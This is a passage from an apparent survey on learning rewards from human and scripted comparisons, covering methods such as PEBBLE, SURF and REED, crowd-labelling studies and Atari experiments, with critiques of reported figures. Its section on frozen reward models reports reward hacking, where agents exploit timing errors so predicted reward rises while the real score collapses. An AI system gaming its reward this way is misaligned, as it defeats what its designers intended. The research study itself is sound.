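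On the four-legged figure, the equal and skipping raters produced better agents than the perfect rater, although they gave fewer definite answers. A likely reason for the equal rater's result is that "equally good" shows that the gap is small, whereas picking a winner gives only the order.

Lee and colleagues also tested the adjustment for random answers that Christiano and colleagues built into their loss function. It brought only marginal gains, even when the rater erred one time in ten.

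### Exploring first and relabelling the past

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, start from the problem that an untrained agent gives raters little to judge. Its first clips all show similar flailing, and a choice between them says almost nothing about the task. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone labels anything, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

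$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those already stored. A state far from everything in storage earns more, so the agent learns to move in varied ways, and the first comparisons cover a wider range of behaviour.

The second change lets the agent reuse its experience. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from new behaviour and then discard it, because stored rewards go out of date as the reward model changes. For example, an early reward model might score falling forwards highly because raters have not yet seen the agent walk, and an algorithm that learns from stored steps would keep learning from that mistaken score. PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes, which takes more computation but no extra labels.

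With 1,400 comparisons on running and walking tasks, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward. The updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method fell short of its own true-reward counterpart, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. When Lee, Smith and Abbeel added the two changes one at a time on the four-legged figure, relabelling improved performance substantially and exploration improved it further. They also found that the reward model learned more from whole clips than from single steps.

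### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Raters' time is used more efficiently if the program selects only questions whose answers will change the reward model. An influential robotics paper on this approach, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia, 2017), treated the reward as a weighted sum of features and chose the question expected to rule out the most candidate weights. The ideal question would be the one that most improves the final agent, but finding it would require predicting everything the agent might do after each possible answer. With neural networks, researchers use substitute criteria that take less computation.

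One substitute, used by Christiano and colleagues, is the disagreement between three reward models. Another is entropy, which is highest when a model's predicted chance of a win is near 50%. The two measures can differ. If all three models predict 50%, the entropy is at its maximum and the disagreement is zero.

In both *PEBBLE* and *B-Pref*, the two substitutes worked better than random choice on the four-legged figure. They made no difference on the simpler two-legged walker and a running figure. A third approach, choosing pairs that differ as much as possible from one another, did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Uncertain pairs are often close, so the equal rater rated them "equally good" more often, but the agents still learned more from them. Human raters may find the same pairs hard to judge, which isn't a problem for a scripted rater.

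The timing of the questions mattered less. Lee and colleagues compared asking more questions early, asking more late, and asking the same number throughout, and found no large difference on most tasks.

### Labels that no rater gives

Other methods add training data without asking raters for more answers. SURF (Park and colleagues, 2022) uses pseudo-labels. The reward model predicts the winner of pairs that no rater has seen, and if it is confident enough, its prediction is added to the training data. If a confident prediction is wrong, training on it reinforces the mistake. Muslimani and Taylor ran SURF with a confidence threshold of 0.99 and four unlabelled pairs for each labelled one. SURF also crops clips at random, for example from 60 steps to between 45 and 55, and keeps the original answer, so one label can be used for many slightly different pairs.

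Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, use the stored behaviour in another way. In their method, REED, part of the reward network first learns to predict the state that follows each action. One variant trains the network to match the next state, and a contrastive variant trains it to pick out the true next state from others. This training needs no labels, so it can use every step the agent has taken. A final layer then learns from the comparisons. If two actions both tip a cup over, the network should already represent them as similar, so a comparison involving one also informs the reward predicted for the other.

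Muslimani and Taylor record 50,000 steps of random movement as easily produced examples of bad behaviour. They label every step with the lowest possible reward and train the reward model on these labels before asking for comparisons. The agent also trains on this data and changes its behaviour, so raters don't spend time on movements that the model already scores as bad. Across nine tasks and four existing methods, this approach significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 experiments and never significantly harmed it. The existing methods received the same random data, so the gain came from how the new method used it. The labels are not always right, since some random steps of the four-legged figure earned a true reward of almost 1.

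They also replaced comparisons with scores, and as few as 60 scores produced an agent comparable to one trained on the true reward. But each score was the clip's exact true return. A person's score would be much less precise, so the result doesn't show that human raters could train an agent with fewer scores than comparisons.

### How many labels each task takes

Metcalf and colleagues compared several of these methods with a perfect rater. Two of them, RUNE and MRN, also build on PEBBLE. RUNE rewards the agent for exploring where the reward models disagree, and MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates fit the comparisons. The figures show each agent's performance as a share of that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training, so they reflect speed as well as the final result. A value above 1 means the agent did better than the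 one trained on the true reward. The standard deviation between runs was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so small gaps mean little.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | REED, matching | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
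| | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Arm: press button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | failed | 0.49 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | failed | 0.65 |
| Arm: sweep into goal | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | failed | 0.21 |
| | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | failed | 0.47 |

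On the walking and running tasks, REED with 50 comparisons came fairly close to PEBBLE with 500, and on the four-legged figure it did better. Metcalf and colleagues describe this as an order-of-magnitude saving. In their abstract, they claim that REED reaches 83% of true-reward performance on the four-legged figure with 50 comparisons, but in their results table 83% is MRN's score and the better REED variant reaches 65%.

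The methods save far fewer labels on the robot arm tasks. With 10,000 comparisons from a scripted rater that makes no errors, no method got past 0.68 on the button task or 0.48 on the sweeping task. Fifty labels can be enough to teach a simulated figure to walk, but these results don't suggest that so few would be enough to teach an arm to handle objects.

### Errors on clips that are hard to judge

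The mistaken rater is equally likely to err on every pair, but people err more often when two clips look alike or when the decisive detail is small. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives the example of a football that is barely visible in the frame. The paper models the probability of a reversed answer as a function $N(\sigma^1, \sigma^2)$ of the two clips. If $N$ is constant, errors are equally likely on every pair, as with the mistaken rater.

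If 30% of labels are wrong at random, the better clip in every pair still wins 70% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. This gap is too small but has the right sign, and more labels make the sign more certain. If the same 30% of errors all fall on the pairs that are hardest to judge, every label for those pairs is wrong. The reward model then learns the reverse order for them, and collecting more labels with the same errors doesn't correct it.

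Errors of this kind are also hard to filter out. Li and colleagues used RIME, a 2024 method that distrusts an answer when it conflicts strongly with the reward model's own prediction. Where the model has no firm prediction, a wrong answer doesn't stand out. They concentrated errors on clips with similar movements, on pairs the reward model was unsure about, or on pairs that combined the two, and measured the agent's final return, averaged over five runs:

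| Where the errors fall | Two-legged walk, 10% / 30% wrong | Cheetah run, 10% / 30% wrong | Four-legged walk, 10% / 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 848 / 363 | 652 / 473 | 575 / 313 |
| Similar movements | 777 / 517 | 585 / 381 | 443 / 214 |
| Reward model unsure | 918 / 498 | 550 / 182 | 460 / 195 |
| Similar and unsure | 762 / 369 | 562 / 295 | 326 / 156 |

On the running and four-legged tasks, all three kinds of concentrated error did more damage than random errors. Results on the two-legged walk were mixed, and at a 30% error rate, random errors did slightly more damage than the others. Returns often varied by well over 100 points between runs. The most consistent result came from combining causes of error at a 10% error rate. Li and colleagues tried three combinations on each task, and all nine gave a lower return than random errors.

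These raters may give more wrong answers than a confused person would. For the errors tied to the reward model's uncertainty, Li and colleagues reversed every answer in the affected group. A person who couldn't tell two clips apart would guess, and about half of the guesses would be right. The stochastic rater in *B-Pref* is closer to this, since it errs mostly on close pairs and is wrong at most half the time. Reversing every answer better models someone who consistently misreads what is on the screen.

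Errors in comparing similar clips can also do little harm, because clips that look alike often deserve similar rewards. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model, a network that can answer written questions about images, compare pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. The model was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on similar images, yet the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when errors were random and equally frequent. A larger model was wrong only 7% of the time, and in that case random errors did less harm than the model's own (returns of −22 and −158), though Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once.

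They also used the running task to test methods without a filter. SURF often did worst. They attribute this to its pseudo-labels multiplying the label errors, but SURF also scored lowest on that task in Metcalf and colleagues' test with 500 perfect labels, so the errors may not be the cause.

### From scripted answers to human ones

Scripted raters are well suited to comparing methods because each method is tested with the same rater, task and number of questions, so a difference in the result comes from the method. The resulting ranking holds only for the kind of answers the program gives. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) says that human labels would differ from its program's labels in form, scarcity and noise, but its experiments dealt only with noise.

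People may also want something that the benchmark's reward leaves out. Lee, Smith and Abbeel found that an agent trained on the standard walking reward achieved the maximum score while using only one leg. A scripted rater uses that same reward, so it would not penalise this gait. The researchers taught the figure to walk on both legs by making 200 comparisons themselves. With 50 comparisons, they also taught a one-legged figure to do a backflip, for which the benchmark has no reward.

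Muslimani and Taylor tested their method with 16 people because earlier work had found discrepancies between scripted and human feedback. Seven people gave 40 comparisons for each of two methods on swinging up a pendulum, and twelve gave 48 for each on swinging up a pole on a moving cart; three people did both tasks. Their method, which trains on random movement first, significantly improved on PEBBLE in both tasks, in either learning speed or the final result. On the cart task, it performed about as well with human answers as with scripted ones.

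There was no significant difference between participants with and without a background in computer science, but only three people had none. On the pendulum, final returns averaged 642 for those with the background and 328 for those without. This gap is large, but the sample is too small to confirm or rule out a real difference. The tasks were also easy to judge, because the goal was a pole standing upright and the instructions told participants to prefer the clip in which it swung higher.

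## Experiments with non-expert human raters in simulation

Two studies have paid lay raters to do what Muslimani and Taylor's 16 participants did, but on a larger scale. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare clips of simulated robots and video games while the agents were still learning. Yuan and colleagues had crowdworkers label stored recordings. Both teams also trained agents on the same tasks with scripted feedback, so their results show what changes when people give the feedback instead.

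### What the contractors judged

For each comparison, a contractor watched two clips, each about a second and a half long in the robot tasks, and picked the one in which "better things happen", judging only by what was on the screen. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer on average. The short instructions for the one-legged hopper told them to judge first by movement to the right and to use height to break ties. For an arm reaching towards a red dot, they were to rate being near the dot for a while and then far from it as worse than staying at a medium distance throughout.

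Christiano and colleagues first altered the tasks so that a viewer could judge them. The standard rewards penalize large motor torques, which nobody can see in a video, so they removed that penalty. They also stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because the agent would have learned from early endings, without any help from a rater, that falling is bad.

A quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. The rate of comparison requests then fell during training, reaching half its initial value after two million time steps. Contractors followed this schedule only roughly, and the hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from it on that task.

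### Human answers against scripted ones

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, using 700 human labels for one agent per task and 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted labels for the others. Human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task. With 700 labels, agents came close to those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 scripted labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward.

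The evidence about lay raters is weaker than these results suggest. The scripted and true-reward results are averages of five runs, but each task had only one run with human labels. Because time was short, one author labelled the reaching arm and running cheetah tasks instead of contractors. Contractors therefore labelled only one run for each of six robot tasks, and a modest gap between one run and an average could easily be due to chance.

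On the four-legged Ant, the agent trained on human answers did significantly better than those trained on scripted answers. The instructions told contractors to put standing upright first and to use speed only to break ties. The benchmark's reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but a less useful one. The contractors and the program were therefore using different criteria, and the better result is partly due to whoever wrote the instructions. Lay raters who follow such instructions can provide answers that reflect an expert's judgement of what matters.

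Seven Atari games were a harder test. Contractors played each game for five minutes before rating it, and each agent learned from 5,500 of their labels. These human labels worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may have come from mistakes, different standards among contractors who labelled the same run, and bursts of labelling that concentrated the labels on a few game situations.

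In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's own score. Raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, while one trained on scripted labels eventually performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The researchers think short Qbert clips may be confusing and hard to evaluate, which wouldn't affect a program that adds up the points in each clip.

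### Behaviour that has no reward function

The same method taught three behaviours for which no reward existed:

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper does backflips | 900, in under an hour | Flips, lands upright and repeats consistently |
| Cheetah moves forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
| Enduro car keeps level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of the episode, but changes of background confuse it |

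The authors gave all of these answers themselves, so the backflip is good evidence that comparisons can convey a goal that is hard to write down, but not that a contractor could have conveyed it. Later methods needed fewer answers. PEBBLE needed 50 comparisons for a backflip, and Yuan and colleagues taught a two-legged figure to do repeated front flips with 200 human answers.

### Scores, clip length and timing

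Christiano and colleagues also changed one part of their method at a time to see how much each mattered. They used scripted labels in all these tests, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per game, so the results concern the form and timing of labels, not human error.

In one test, the program gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of a comparison, and the reward model learned to predict that total. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though the program's scores were more accurate than people's would have been. The researchers think the totals were hard to fit because the size of the rewards varies a great deal. On the games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither form was consistently better. However, Muslimani and Taylor later trained good agents on as few as 60 exact scores, which suggests that scores did worse in 2017 partly because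 of how the reward model was fitted to them.

Collecting every label before training seriously hurt performance, as the first section described, and in Pong it sometimes led to rallies that never ended. The labels contained no errors, so the harm came entirely from their timing, and more careful raters would not have prevented it.

Clips also worked far better than single moments. Longer clips gave more information per question but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer rose in proportion to clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range.

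### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, computing cost about $25 and 5,000 labels cost about $36, the latter based on five hours of work at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns, since computing cost nearly as much as the labels.

The estimate is based on 3.6 seconds per label and leaves out recruiting, writing instructions, checking answers and the five minutes of play. It also covers only one run. At the same rate, the 240,000 answers needed to test one method on the whole *B-Pref* benchmark would take 240 hours and cost about $1,700. Many laboratories could afford that, but keeping raters available during 240 separate training runs may be a bigger obstacle than paying them.

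### A crowd with worked examples and a filter

Yuan and colleagues avoided the scheduling problem by labelling existing recordings. Their roughly 100 workers, aged 18 to 45, came from many occupations. For most tasks, the workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips, with each clip lasting about two to four seconds.

The researchers tested the worked examples and the filter described in the first section on one task, a simulated car turning left across a junction. Experts labelled 300 clips as a reference. Crowd workers then labelled 100 clips in each of five rounds, under three conditions. The first gave workers only the task description, the second added the worked examples, and the third added the filter as well. Each addition raised accuracy significantly, and the final labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time.

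The 98% partly reflects the filter's design, because removing labels for disagreeing with experts raises agreement with experts. It shows that the filter works, but not that an average worker is 98% accurate. The left-turn task is also easy to reduce to a checklist. A car that reaches the end beats one that doesn't, a car that crashes or leaves the road loses to one that stays on it, and otherwise the faster car wins. Other tasks required more judgement. On the walking task, workers had to decide whether a figure was "walking abnormally", and the pilot doesn't show how well the filter works on judgements like that.

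The walking instructions also differed from the benchmark's reward. They described walking on one leg as abnormal and told workers to prefer a normal walk even if it covered less ground. As the previous section described, an agent can get the maximum benchmark score while using only one leg. The instructions were therefore closer than the benchmark's reward to what people want from a walking robot, but Yuan and colleagues used that reward to evaluate the resulting policies.

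### Crowd labels, scripted labels and hand-designed rewards

Yuan and colleagues trained policies on the hand-designed reward, a reward learned from a scripted rater that used the hand-designed one, and a reward learned from the crowd. The figures below are for IQL, the most consistent of the three offline reinforcement learning algorithms they tried. Except for driving, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Where there are two figures, the first is for a simple reward network and the second is for a transformer, which takes earlier moments into account when scoring each moment.

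| Task family | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, walking and hopping (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 / 69.9 | 73.3 / 69.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (6 datasets) | 57.2 | 58.9 / 57.7 | 55.9 / 56.1 |
| Robot hand (9 datasets) | 59.4 | 53.5 / 55.4 | 49.3 / 54.1 |
| Driving (3 scenarios), share of successful trips | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Crowd labels did about as well as scripted ones in the first two families and slightly worse on the robot hand. Both did worse than the hand-designed reward on running and the robot hand. These are averages, and individual scores varied widely for reasons unrelated to the raters. On one hopper dataset, the same crowd labels produced a score of 87 with the simple network and 23 with the transformer. With another algorithm, CQL, the simple network scored 2.

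The robot-hand average is particularly uninformative. Three of its nine datasets consist of expert recordings, on which every kind of reward led to a score above 90. On the other door and hammer datasets, no reward led to a score above 7, including the hand-designed one. Only the remaining two datasets, in which the hand turns a pen, show differences between the rewards.

In driving, the crowd's advantage comes from one scenario:

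| Scenario | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a straight road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Left turn across a junction | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The hand-designed reward, which the researchers revised several times, combines eight terms, including 20 points for arriving, minus 40 for a collision and smaller amounts for lane changes and elapsed time. The crowd was instructed to prioritize arriving and not crashing, which is close to what the success rate measures. This may explain the gain on the left turn, but the hand-designed reward did better in the other two scenarios, where the crowd's instructions had the same priorities. Yuan and colleagues show one left turn in which the car trained on the hand-designed reward hits the vehicle ahead, while the crowd-trained car stops and waits. Overall,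 the crowd-trained cars were not slower in that scenario.

Agents trained on crowd labels scored higher than agents trained on scripted labels in all five Atari games. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. In Breakout it was large, with average scores of 33.5 for crowd labels and 3.0 for scripted labels, but agents trained on the hand-designed reward scored 79.9. Yuan and colleagues describe the crowd-label results as comparable to those from the hand-designed reward in all the games, which overstates the Breakout result.

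In Qbert, where the 2017 agent had failed when trained on human labels, the crowd-trained agent slightly outscored the one trained on the game's own reward. The crowd had played the game for at least ten minutes before labeling, but the crowd-trained agent also learned from recordings of a partly trained player. The 2017 agent had to learn the game through its own exploration, so the improvement can't be attributed to better labels alone.

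The study also used crowd labels in a small test of how to choose which pairs raters compare, a question earlier work had studied mainly with scripted raters. With 100 crowd labels on the hopper dataset mentioned above, choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed led to a score of 63, against 43 for random pairs and 45 for pairs with high entropy. The study reports the same test on a maze task, but two of the three maze scores, along with their spread between runs, are identical to results for other set-ups in the main tables. These may be copying errors, so only the hopper result is usable.

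### How far the offline results test the labels

In offline training, a bad reward often doesn't lead to a bad policy, so similar scores for crowd and scripted labels are weak evidence that the labels are equally good. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that policies performed surprisingly well on many benchmark datasets even when the rewards were completely wrong. One example is the hopper from D4RL, the collection from which Yuan and colleagues took their running, maze and robot-hand recordings.

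Offline algorithms have built-in pessimism that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. If the recordings show a hopper that mostly stays on its feet, the policy will also keep it upright, whatever the reward model has learned.

Yuan and colleagues compare good rewards with one another, and their main results include no policy trained on random or reversed labels. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of a crowd-trained policy's score comes from the crowd's labels. The Breakout scores show that the reward does matter on some of their tasks. They also found that reward models trained on crowd labels tracked the hand-designed reward closely, step by step, on four running, walking and hopping datasets. This match is better evidence of label quality than the policies' scores, because the recordings can make up for a bad reward model in a policy's score but not in this comparison.

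The 2017 experiments don't have this weakness. Their agents started from random behaviour and had no recordings to learn from, so they could only have learned the task from the labels. However, each task had only one run with human labels.

### Pen labels that contradict the reward

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable estimate of human label quality on the pen tasks, in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen until it lines up with a target pen. Human comparisons contradicted the benchmark's true reward 60% of the time on one pen dataset and 55% on the other, whereas random answers would have contradicted it about 50% of the time.

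These labels came from *Preference Transformer* (2023), which introduced the transformer reward model mentioned above, and not from the *Uni-RLHF* crowd. They cover 100 pairs of 100-step clips, while the crowd's pen data has 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips for each dataset. Yuan and colleagues describe the earlier labels as small batches of expert feedback, so the 60% and 55% figures shouldn't count against lay raters.

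The two teams draw opposite conclusions when human and scripted labels disagree. Yuan and colleagues cite a high rate of disagreement with the earlier human labels as a sign that scripted labels may be misleading. Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise in the human labels and argue that this noise is the main limit on their method's pen results.

If the raters had guessed on 100 pairs, the number of contradictions would typically fall between 45 and 55, and 60 would be unusual but not extraordinary. Either careless answers or clips too similar to tell apart could produce these figures, so we can't tell which explanation is correct from the count alone.

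Human raters could also disagree with a scripted rater because they have a different idea of success. Suppose the reward is one point for every step on which the pen is aligned. In one clip, the hand keeps the pen aligned for the first 70 steps and then lets it slip. In another, it aligns the pen at step 60 and keeps it there for the last 40. The first clip scores higher, 70 to 40, but most people would probably say that only the second hand succeeded. The crowd's instructions for the pen task also favour the second clip, since the criterion is whether the pen "eventually" matches the target. *Preference Transformer* starts from a similar idea, and its reward model gives some moments in a clip more weight than others, whereas a scripted rater counts them all equally.

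Training results don't settle the question either. Yang and colleagues used the disputed labels to train policies that scored 70 and 89 on the two pen datasets. Such high scores would be surprising if the policies depended on the labels and most of the labels were reversed. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), policies trained only on preferences scored 76 and 75, well above the 42 to 54 for standard algorithms trained on the true reward. The paper conjectures that the standard algorithms struggle to control a hand with 24 joints, which would mean the advantage came from the method and not from the quality of the labels.

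Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. IQL with the true reward scored 54 and 51 on the pen datasets in that study, but 78 and 83 in *Uni-RLHF*. This gap of 25 to 32 points, for the same algorithm and tasks, is larger than most differences one might attribute to the labels. Within *Uni-RLHF*, pen scores were 57 to 66 with crowd labels and 50 to 65 with scripted labels, so there is no sign that the crowd labels were worse for these tasks.

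To support their reading, Yang and colleagues added artificial errors to scripted labels on four tasks with a four-legged robot. As the share of corrupted labels approached 50%, the preference-based methods all got worse and their own method lost much of its lead. This confirms that random errors do damage, but not that the pen labels contain them. The corruption may also have been milder than the disagreement in the pen labels. In the detailed description of the procedure, a corrupted answer is either reversed or changed to a tie. If the two are equally likely, corrupting half of the clear answers leaves twice as many correct answers as reversed ones. On the pen tasks, contradictions outnumber agreements.

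A second person labeling the same pen clips would help more. If the two raters agreed with each other but not with the reward, they would probably share a standard that the reward leaves out. If they disagreed with each other too, either the clips would be ambiguous or one of the raters would be careless. Having them label a few pairs with an obvious answer would show which.

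## Demonstrations, scores and comparisons tested on the same tasks

The experiments so far mostly tested comparisons against hand-written rewards. To find out whether a person should compare clips, score them or perform the task, researchers have to test each type of label on the same task. Several teams have done this, though most of their labels came from scripted raters.

### An expert player and a rater on nine Atari games

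Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used recordings of an expert game tester playing nine games. They trained agents in four ways:

- Imitation: the agent only learns to copy the tester.
- Comparisons: the agent starts from random play, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.
- Both: the agent first learns to copy the tester, and a rater then compares clips of its play.
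- Both, with automatic labels: a program also pairs early clips of the agent with random clips of the tester and marks the tester's clip as better.

In most runs, a scripted rater judged the comparisons by the game's score, which the agents never saw. Each run used 6,800 comparisons, or a half, a quarter or a sixth of that number. The table gives average scores with 6,800 comparisons. For reference, the last column gives the scores of an agent that had the same recordings and trained on the game's real score.

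| Game | Length of recordings | Tester | Comparisons | Both, with automatic labels | Recordings and real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 43 min | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 12 min | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 47 min | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 37 min | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 min | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
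| Pong | 20 min | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 12 min | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 84 min | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 64 min | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Imitation alone worked poorly, even in games the tester played well. Adding comparisons improved results in every game except Private Eye, and in six games even 1,133 comparisons were enough to do so. In Private Eye, they made results much worse unless the automatic labels were also used.

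The recordings helped most in games where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores. If neither clip contains points, the rater can only call them equal, so an agent that never scores gets no useful feedback. This is the coverage problem from the theory of comparisons, and a few minutes of expert play can solve it. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, gave a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as all of them.

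The recordings hurt performance in Enduro because the tester played badly and the algorithm kept pulling the agent towards the tester's actions. Phasing out this pull during training raised the Enduro score but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The automatic labels hurt performance in Breakout because the tester never used the best strategy, which is to send the ball through a gap so that it bounces behind the wall.

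The combined method still fell far short of the tester in six games. Part of the reason is that comparisons, even from a rater who never errs, show only which clip is better, not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues found that in Seaquest the comparisons didn't show how much more rescuing divers is worth than shooting enemies.

The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the label. With comparisons alone, Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored 1,600 in Enduro and 3,000 in Beamrider. The 2017 agent, which used a different algorithm, scored about 0 in Enduro and about 10,000 in Beamrider. This is another reason not to judge labels by scores from separate studies.

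### Contractors who taught a different goal

In some runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning replaced the scripted rater. Agents trained on the contractors' feedback did about as well in most games as those trained with the scripted rater, but they did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

The contractors gave wrong answers 5% to 10% of the time. To see how much this mattered, Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the scripted answers. Errors at that rate did a lot of harm in Montezuma's Revenge but little in most other games, so random mistakes explain little of the shortfall in Breakout and Pong.

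In those two games, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The reward model trained on their preferences sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalize dying, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this trapped it in repetitive behaviour.

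On the four-legged Ant, contractors beat the scripted rater because their written instructions contained a better criterion. The Atari contractors were told to judge only what they could see, and some added criteria of their own that made the agent worse. Each game had only one run with human labels at each label count, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### What happens when the rater stops

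Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being updated, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed.

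The agent had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly, a problem called reward hacking. The models added up reward fairly accurately over 1,000 steps but less accurately over 25, so an agent could exploit these timing errors to collect reward at slightly the wrong moment.

When a rater kept answering questions during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in performance, especially with noisy labels, but no persistent reward hacking. The scripted answers used to train the frozen reward models contained no errors, as in the 2017 test with labels collected before training, so the harm came from when the answers were collected.

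### Starting with a demonstration and refining it

Few people can operate a robot arm as well as a game tester plays Atari. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore treat a demonstration as a rough first indication of what the person wants. Their method, DemPref, assumes that the reward for a run $\xi$ is a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, and keeps a probability for every possible set of weights $w$. It starts with all weight vectors of length at most 1 equally likely. Demonstrations $\xi^D_i$ change the probabilities to

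$$b^0(w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D\, w \cdot \sum_i \Phi(\xi^D_i)\Big),$$

and each comparison in which the person prefers $\xi_1$ to $\xi_2$ changes them again by the Bradley–Terry rule:

$$b^{k+1}(w) \propto b^k(w) \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (\Phi(\xi_1) - \Phi(\xi_2))}}.$$

The constant $\beta^D$ sets how much to trust the demonstrator's skill.

Suppose a robot arm has to reach a cup behind a vase. The first feature measures how close the gripper gets to the cup, and the second measures how far it stays from the vase. We allow only three sets of weights and set $\beta^D$ to 1 to keep the arithmetic short. The user struggles with the controls, so the arm swings wide of the vase and stops short of the cup, giving a demonstration with features (1, 3). The user then prefers a run with features (3, 2) to one with (1, 3), and a run with (4, 2) to one with (1, 4).

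| What the person wants | Weights | At the start | After the demonstration | After one comparison | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only to reach the cup | (1, 0) | 33% | 7% | 14% | 22% |
| Mainly to reach the cup, but also to avoid the vase | (0.8, 0.6) | 33% | 37% | 56% | 72% |
| Only to avoid the vase | (0, 1) | 33% | 55% | 31% | 6% |

The clumsy demonstration leads the robot to infer that the person mainly wants to avoid the vase, and two comparisons correct this. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) usually sets $\beta^D$ to 0.02, and at that value this demonstration would barely have changed the probabilities. An engineer who knows that the demonstrator is skilled can set $\beta^D$ higher.

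In simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons matched the accuracy of 30 comparisons alone on a driving task, 35 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on reaching with a robot arm. On the robot arm task, three demonstrations worked less well than one, and Palan and colleagues say good demonstrations are harder to produce there.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a proof that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the robot receives it, but a robot that has already seen one can choose better questions. The argument is sound for a single question but less secure for a series, because picking the best next question each time doesn't guarantee the best series.

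### Fifteen people teaching a robot arm

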